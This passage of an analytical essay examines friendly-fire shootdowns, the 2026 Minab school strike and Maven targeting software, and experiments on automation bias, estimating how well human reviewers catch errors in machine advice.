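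The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" in light of all the information available to him, though they accepted that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Their finding contradicts the possible argument that he made no error given the input he had.

### "Stop shooting at us"

The strike group used command by negation, under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior forbids it. Gettysburg announced by radio that it was engaging the first track and did not have to wait for an answer. The battle watch captain on the carrier, who stood in for the admiral, could have stopped the engagement with a verbal order.

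The first sign of trouble came at 11:25, when the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread among the staff, but investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

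The time available was much shorter than five minutes. By Shukla's times, which are rounded to the minute, at most two minutes passed between detecting the jets and firing at the first one. The carrier's staff had seconds to veto that launch once they heard about it, and then about 40 seconds to prevent the second. Even a staff that took a minute to react would have been too late to prevent the second launch, although an order to break off might still have helped while the missile was in flight.

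After that, the missing order mattered mainly for aircraft that Gettysburg had not yet fired on. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. The crew of the second jet had to save themselves. They accelerated with their afterburners and nearly ejected before the missile's motor burned out.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation nevertheless found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. This is a demanding standard for a 40-second gap, but the carrier's approach controllers did have the right information, because the first jet had already checked in with them and was descending through 2,000 feet to land. The staff lacked a quick, reliable way to get that information from the controllers to whoever could stop the shot.

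Investigators also concluded that people across the strike group had enough time to prevent the incident. This is plausible for the hours beforehand, though hard to believe of the last two minutes. The crew could have reported the IFF failures that evening or told the next shift about them. In the 92 minutes between the last strike aircraft's landing and the detection of the two tracks, someone could also have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. Once the team had labelled the jets as missiles, they would have had to ask while facing what looked like an attack.

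### USS Vincennes, 1988

Gettysburg's crew themselves reclassified an "unknown" track as a missile, whereas the Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado before the Patriot crew saw it. A starker example of people introducing an error comes from USS Vincennes, an earlier Aegis cruiser.

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, and the ship's crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's recorded data later showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily on its way to Dubai, although members of the crew had reported it descending towards the ship.

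The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that people under stress had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. Some later analysts suggest that the system's design also helped cause the mistake. The shared tracking network had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old number for another aircraft, which was descending. The radar still measured the airliner's climb correctly, but anyone who looked up the old number would have read out correct data about the wrong plane.

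Human reviewers also make errors. Suppose that a system labels 1,000 tracks and gets one wrong. A reviewer who corrects 90% of wrong labels but spoils 1% of correct ones will remove 0.9 errors on average and add about 10. The labels end up roughly ten times worse, even though the reviewer catches most of the machine's mistakes. Review works much better if the reviewer can only stop an action, because the worst a wrong intervention can then do is prevent a needed shot, though that can still do great harm if the missile is real.

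Better sensors would not have fixed the false reports on Vincennes. Shortly after the Gettysburg incident, TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted that Gettysburg had far more advanced sensors and networks than Vincennes, which made the loss more puzzling. The later findings largely explain it, because much of that equipment was working badly and its users did not know.

### Was it an automation failure?

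Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, makes the strongest case for blaming the ship's systems. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its report and based on unnamed sources, Eyer says the ship had received rushed software with faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew. He says three kinds of message kept getting stuck in the same program: encrypted IFF replies, the identity reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators. If Eyer is right, these seemingly separate checks on a track's identity shared a cause of failure.

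Eyer also explains that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile shot and will not fire at a target that gives a valid encrypted reply. Like a circuit breaker, this safeguard needs no human order. But it blocks a shot only when the reply gets through, so the IFF fault could disable the safeguard as well as mislead the crew.

Some of Eyer's own details, however, implicate the crew. One operator got a valid reply from the jet, but the helicopter landing then interrupted the radar's coverage, and when the jet reappeared the crew identified it as a missile. Another operator recognized the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck and the operator did not follow up by voice. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. Several people had correctly identified the jet, so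 it is hard to accept Eyer's conclusion that the shootdown was inevitable.

Early accounts of such incidents also deserve caution. Initial reports blamed air defences for the Kuwait shootdown of March 2026, but two days after the incident, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed an unnamed official's claim that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets.

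Other sources support part of Eyer's account. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. The investigation lists defects in IFF and in the identity reports sent over Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which can be true only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

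The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention equipment. It blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up, insistently if necessary, when they see a mistake) on the cruiser. There is good evidence for all three. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day pre-deployment joint exercise to two days. The crew did not warn their own helicopter before firing, and they launched the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

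The Navy has an interest in this explanation, since it is easier to replace a captain than to admit that many ships have faulty software. But Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the full investigation faults people at several levels, not only the captain, including for relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

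The two explanations mostly concern different links in the chain. Faulty equipment largely explains why the jets appeared as "unknown". Poor training and communication better explain why the crew treated "unknown" as "missile", and why nobody stopped them. Working IFF would probably have prevented the launches by itself, so this was not purely a human failure. But the crew had been resetting the IFF all week and could have allowed for its faults if they had passed that knowledge on.

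Shukla concludes that command by negation suits a force whose sensors and networks all work, so commanders who know of faults in IFF and data links should tighten control over firing until those systems are repaired. Gettysburg's commanders could not do this because nobody had told them how often the IFF was failing.

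## The Minab school strike, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as part of an Iranian naval base, which it had once been.

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews had a minute or two at most to judge an object that seemed to be flying at them. The target at Minab was a building, and 25 senators noted in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official cited by Michigan Public (2026). But the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed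 by AI*.

### How the record went out of date

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the two were separated between 2013 and 2016. A fence was added, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school also had an online presence for years.

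The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the military's main target database, kept the old label. Officers at US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, then used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reported this from people briefed on the preliminary findings.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst flagged it in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, and nobody copied the note across. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

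The badly outdated label may have been a bigger problem than the age of the satellite pictures. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared, and should have shown a separate school.

Officials also reviewed the site several times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, says in a letter to the defence secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Like the bank's two fraud programs, repeated reviews add little if they all start from the same record.

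Mistakes like this are older than AI. Just Security compares the case with the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly relied on an outdated map.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the main program the US military uses to plan strikes. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and proposes weapons and a direction of attack.

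Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, Albergotti (2026) explains in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Planners click and drag to complete work that used to take hours or days. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for them.

Reports differ on Maven's role in choosing the school. Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners pick in advance from a list built up over decades. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Maven drew its recommendation from that list.

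In that case, Maven may have made no per-step error in the narrow sense, because it processed a wrong record as designed, but it could still have done harm. Just Security suggests the software may have given an old classification a "false aura of analytical confidence". A planner who sees a site in a ranked list, with a weapon already matched to it, may reasonably assume that someone has checked what the building is.

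### The checks before the strike

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing results. Just Security places the likely failure in the second, target development, when officers must confirm that a proposed target is lawful. Several other checks could have caught the mistake.

| Check | Status | What reports say about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the target with current intelligence | Required | Officers reportedly relied on the old label |
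| Warnings about old data in the targeting software | Commanders could bypass them | Commanders reportedly did so |
| Target vetting, which tests the underlying intelligence | Optional | Unclear whether it took place |
| Legal review | Required | A lawyer using the same record would have seen a military site |
| Human look at the target 24 to 48 hours before | Usual practice | No report that anyone raised a doubt |
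| Computer comparison of old and new images | When a reviewer flags an anomaly | Unclear whether anyone asked for it |

Reviewers would request the image comparison only after noticing something odd, but without it they had little reason to notice anything. An automatic comparison for every target would not have required anyone to be suspicious first.

CNN's sources said that the targeting software contained alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources cited in CNN's follow-up by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the commanders made an error of their own, because unlike the Patriot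 crew that shot down the Tornado, they had been warned that their information might be wrong.

The reported alerts indicated only that the intelligence was old and needed rechecking, not that the building was a school. A commander who sees the same alert on many targets, most of them still military, may come to treat it as routine. That helps explain the decision but hardly excuses it when the target is a fixed building and the attacker chooses the date. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

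There may have been one more chance to stop the attack after the first missile hit. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that after the first the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. It is not known whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the other missiles arrived, or could still have stopped them.

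### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). At 1,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each, enough time to do little more than read the target's label.

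But the military does not have to use a single reviewer, or begin on the day of the attack. Suppose that a proper check takes one person an hour, which allows time to look at recent images, search public sources and read the file. A thousand targets then need 1,000 hours of work. If all of it had to happen within the 24 hours, about 42 people would have to be checking at any moment. The number of staff depends on how early they start:

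| Time to check 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 125 |
| 2 days | 63 |
| 4 weeks of five working days | 7 |

The estimate of one hour per target is a guess, and some targets would need far longer. Planners also have to check targets they never strike, and they add new ones late. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says the military reportedly added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Even if the true workload was five times larger, about 32 people could have done it in four weeks, a small number for a military preparing a major war. They would have to be trained analysts, though, and Shanahan said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, after the military had concentrated on counterterrorism for two decades.

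Keeping up after the first day would also have been possible. The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day over the 38 days. At an hour per target, 43 people could have handled that by working eight hours a day with no days off.

The pressure at Minab came from the number of targets. A Patriot crew cannot delay a real missile, but Central Command could have hired more reviewers, begun earlier or struck fewer targets on the first day. The time available, counted from the analyst's note in 2019, was more than six years.

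Speed has advantages in war. A large first strike gives the enemy less time to hide or disperse, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute cites a better example, an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat information to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which makes aircrews safer. Although this is a strong argument for speed when a missile could hit a plane in the next minute, it is weak for a building that planners could have looked at a month earlier.

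Striking more targets also produces more errors, even when accuracy stays the same. If one target record in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a list of 100 targets will probably contain no such record, but a campaign of 13,000 will contain about 13. A faster planning system therefore needs more checking or better records to keep the number of wrong strikes constant.

### People, data or AI

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, said in March 2026 that people were to blame. They said analysts missed the changes in the images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search might have been enough to catch it, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

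Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings told Bloomberg about outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026), another account of the unreleased review, adds cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Its headline mentions only AI, but its summary lists reliance on AI as one of three contributing causes.

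The size of the staff cuts is uncertain. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, a weaker source, claims that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one. The team mainly studied strikes afterwards, so the cuts would not directly explain a missed check beforehand, but they would make a pattern of bad targets harder to notice.

Sources on each side may have reasons to favour their version. People close to the targeting programme might want to protect a valuable tool, while officers under investigation might prefer to attribute part of the failure to software. Both accounts begin with a wrong record that people failed to correct, but they differ over whether confidence in Maven weakened the later checks. Such an effect is plausible, because people in experiments readily approve a machine's advice, but only the full investigation could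 show it.

Albergotti makes a good point that AI could have found the school, but the military apparently used AI to speed up the planning of strikes without using it to check the old records they depended on. That human decision made the bad record more dangerous.

Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person with the authority to stop a strike cannot usefully review it if they don't know the target is a school.

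### What is known, and how

The public evidence is strong on what hit the building and much weaker on why.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The building had been a school for years | Satellite images and the school's online presence |
| A US Tomahawk missile hit it | Missile fragments, video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, and officials' accounts of the preliminary inquiry |
| An analyst flagged the change in 2019 | Press reports about the unreleased investigation |
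| Commanders bypassed warnings | Three anonymous CNN sources |
| Over-reliance on Maven and staff cuts contributed | Press accounts of an unreleased Pentagon review |

The senators' letter attributes the claims about the analyst and the warnings to press reports and qualifies them with "if accurate". President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

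Counts of the dead also vary. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and EconoTimes reports a United Nations mission's figure of 157. Just Security and Michigan Public put the total at 165 or more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the senators say at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) says about 180. Iranian state media give the highest figure, 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The totals differ by at most 26, but the number of children ranges from about 120 to 168, so the sources also disagree about what share of the dead were children.

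### What Central Command changed

The military was slow to study its mistake. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that it had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school. According to Cohen, the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week. But by early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together.

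The investigation's interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see them, Cohen's sources said. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the results matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Minab supports at least the second half of that claim. If one old record could put a school on the list, others might too, and US forces struck some 12,000 more targets in just over five weeks.

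By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also now uses more public information and has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before it authorizes a strike.

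These changes would probably have flagged this school. Its fence, playground and online presence were all visible in public sources, which are independent of the military's database. A program that looked only at the database would have repeated the error. Comparing the database with public sources does not require advanced AI. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

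A specific flag is also much cheaper to follow up than a general warning about old data. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and that the software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It raises

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true flags, and
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones.

Seven people could check these 58 or so flags in about a day, at an hour each. If half the records were old enough to trigger an age warning, reviewers would have 500 to check, a day's work for 63 people. These rates are invented, and the military has published no measured rates for the new checks. The software would also miss one of the ten wrong records, and reviewers who came to trust it might not look at the 941 targets it did not flag.

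According to reports about Minab, people had a warning and went ahead anyway. A warning that the target appears to be a school would be harder to dismiss than one that the record is old, but it would still not help if a commander in a hurry could bypass it. A stricter rule would keep any target with an unresolved warning off the strike list until a named person had checked it. This would delay some legitimate strikes, though for fixed buildings the delay would usually do little harm. The public accounts mention stronger review procedures, but not whether commanders can still override a warning.

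Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. That restriction is sensible, since a program that could rewrite them might spread its own mistakes to every later user. But an analyst who accepts a flag then also has to get the database changed. If nobody corrects the underlying record, the school may come off one day's list and return on the next.

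## Experiments on people who check machine advice

It is still unclear whether planners checked the Minab target less carefully because Maven had listed it. Experiments can test for this effect directly, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can measure how people perform without it. In these experiments, people who check a machine's advice catch some of its errors, but they also overrule advice that is correct. In the cases the machine gets wrong, they often make far fewer correct decisions than people working without its advice.

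### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists distinguish two errors that come from relying too much on a machine. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes cases of both outside the laboratory. In 2016, a Tesla driver who was watching a film died in a crash after the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In Britain, 736 people who ran local post offices were wrongfully prosecuted because others accepted figures from a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that those figures were wrong.

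Teaching people to question advice may prevent commission errors, but an omission error involves no advice to question. To avoid one, people have to keep watching the original data while nothing seems to be happening, which is tedious and hard to sustain.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display could help someone who didn't look, but probably not someone who believes the machine knows better. They count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available and the person had a reasonable chance to use it. An analyst with 86 seconds per target might not have that chance, and so might let nearly every error through without showing automation bias.

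### The engine fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports the best-known experiment, which compared electronic checklists with a paper one during a simulated engine fire. As Jovchevski and colleagues retell it, a faulty automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and about 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

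The automated checklist tripled the error rate, from 25% of pilots to 75%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), however, gives the 75% as a share of crews, not individual pilots.

In another simulation, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway.

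In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers weaken the defence that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine, because they show that the pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it.

### How much the students added

Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, tested 80 students for both kinds of error on a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes the task. Students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded within ten seconds when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges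 and map never were.

Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

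The aid was still worth having. Students who used it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who worked alone. But Skitka notes that their accuracy was almost exactly that of the aid itself. Splitting up the averages shows why:

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct responses by students with the aid | Correct responses from copying the aid perfectly |
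|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 88 |
| Aid gave no warning | 6 | 3.56 | 0 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 88 |

On average, the students responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but failed on 4.97 of those it got right, so they added a net gain of less than one correct response in 100. Some of the failures were probably slips by people busy with a joystick, which would happen under any arrangement. In practice, the gains and losses may also differ greatly in importance, since stopping one wrongful missile launch could outweigh a great many missed button presses.

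### Identifying aircraft

Skitka had only 80 volunteers, all American students. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Each person judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

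People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most background. The pattern is plausible, but only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the finding for those with the most background depends largely on how familiar people said they were with AI and how much they used it.

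In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which people could work out the right answer from the picture.

| Share of rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
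|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change to the right answer when the AI recommended it | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first row understates the problem because about half the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets followed it, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

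The second row is harder to interpret. The researchers label it algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and conclude that aversion was much more common than over-trust. But 702 people did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the 45% is very weak evidence of distrust.

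The gap between cadets and the public on wrong advice is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%). They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The gap persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and many people began using AI in that time.

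### People who should have trusted the AI more

Better evidence of under-trust comes from a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each judged 30 statements and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They could search the web, and for each statement they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and the researchers had adjusted them so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% likely were true.

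From these results, the researchers calculated how accurate different arrangements would be:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% |

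A second experiment tested these arrangements, apart from the AI alone, and came within 1.6 percentage points of each prediction.

As in Skitka's study, people with the machine did almost exactly as well as the machine alone. But they lost accuracy in a different way, because they often didn't copy the AI when it was confident, though they would have done better if they had. When it gave even odds, they were right 62% of the time, clearly better than a coin toss.

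The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own findings. Of the statements they marked as certainly true, 16% were false. They also took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds, but the reduced effort made their own information only slightly less accurate.

The human contribution may shrink further as models improve. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement sent far fewer statements to people and barely beat the AI alone. These people were untrained and spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, so professional fact-checkers might add more.

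In some tasks, designers already prefer that people not intervene. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, do not touch the control stick during a catapult launch, because a crash is more likely if they make a manual correction than if they leave the computer in control, according to Kahn (2025) in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*.

### How over-trust and under-trust coexist

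These findings are compatible because a reviewer first gathers evidence and then weighs it, and can make opposite mistakes at the two stages. The fact-checkers put less effort into searching when the AI was confident, and then relied too heavily on what they had found.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice probably matters too. Skitka's students could save effort by pressing the button the aid recommended. In the aircraft task, people had to answer before the advice arrived, so changing their answer to follow it meant admitting a mistake. Asking people for their own answer first may therefore reduce over-trust but increase under-trust.

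The same level of trust in a machine can be too high for some cases and too low for others. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of a machine's recommendations in both routine and unusual cases. Among 100 routine cases where the machine is right 99% of the time, the reviewer rejects ten recommendations, nearly all of them good. Among 100 unusual cases where it is right half the time, the reviewer accepts about 45 bad ones. Telling the reviewer to trust the machine less would help in the unusual cases but do harm in the routine ones, so the reviewer needs a way to tell them apart.

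Trust can also change over time. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed them. The Patriot crew may have reacted similarly when they ignored 15 missiles on their screen the day after their battery fired at a friendly jet, although they were probably right to ignore them.

People's reported trust in an aid is a poor guide to their behavior. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

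### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Training has helped in some experiments, but only with certain errors. In Skitka's second study, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Those given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Telling students that they must verify every directive did not reduce this significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining both kinds of error and how to avoid them cut the average by about a third, to 2.59, but none of these measures reduced omission errors.

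Professional experience does not reliably prevent errors when people use machine advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, but in a study of pilots, the experienced ones were more prone to omission errors.

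**Accountability** has a less certain effect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this did not significantly improve or worsen it. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the instruments more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an organization should not expect much from merely naming someone as the responsible reviewer.

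Workload and time pressure probably worsen automation bias, but it can occur without a heavy workload. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it even in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace. In the aircraft experiments, people had seven or ten seconds to decide, and the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft was visible. The figures for cadets and the public come only from the easier rounds, so they do not measure how much a few extra seconds would have helped.

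**Rare errors** may be the hardest problem, because errors become rarer as machines become more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less carefully when errors are rare is partly a sensible use of effort. If each check takes a minute and one case in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors will find one for about every 24 hours of work, and few people can stay attentive for that long with so little to find.

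Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and about half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong. Most machines in use are far more reliable, so their reviewers may miss a larger share of errors than the participants did, although these machines will make fewer errors.

### What a reviewer does to the error rate

Suppose a machine makes an error in 1% of steps, and a reviewer working alone would catch and correct 70% of those errors before the next step. When the machine presents its output with confidence, the same reviewer catches only 30%. These figures are invented, but the drop is slightly smaller than the one in the engine-fire study. If the machine presents all its output with confidence, including its mistakes, the results over a chain of 100 steps are as follows.

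| Review | Errors that get through, per 10,000 steps | Chance that 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37% |
| Reviewer who catches 30% | 70 | 50% |
| Reviewer who catches 70% | 30 | 74% |

The reviewer still helps, but the machine's confidence more than doubles the number of errors that get through. If an engineer measured the reviewer's skill without the machine and assumed it would stay the same, they would expect the chain to succeed about three times in four, but it would succeed half the time.

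Improving the machine does not always make up for a reviewer catching fewer errors. Suppose a new version halves the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but its good record lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 30%. The rate of uncorrected errors then rises from 0.30% to 0.35%.

In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's reported confidence matched its accuracy, so people had good reason to spend less time on the statements it rated with high confidence. The reviewer in the example can't use confidence to decide where to look, because the machine reports the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

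A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers look at the same screen, because they tend to miss the same errors. If each catches 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the chain succeeds about 61% of the time. But suppose that 60 of every 100 errors look convincing on the screen, so nobody who relies on it can catch them. The first reviewer catches 30 of the other 40, and the second catches the same proportion of the remaining ten, or 7.5. Together they catch 37.5%, and the chain succeeds about 53% of the time, only slightly more than with one reviewer.

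Skitka's experiment with pairs supports the same conclusion. The researchers found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error. The average for all students, alone and in pairs combined, was 1.85 missed events out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss only about 10%. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, which put pairs at a slight disadvantage, but second reviewers in real organizations usually have other work too.

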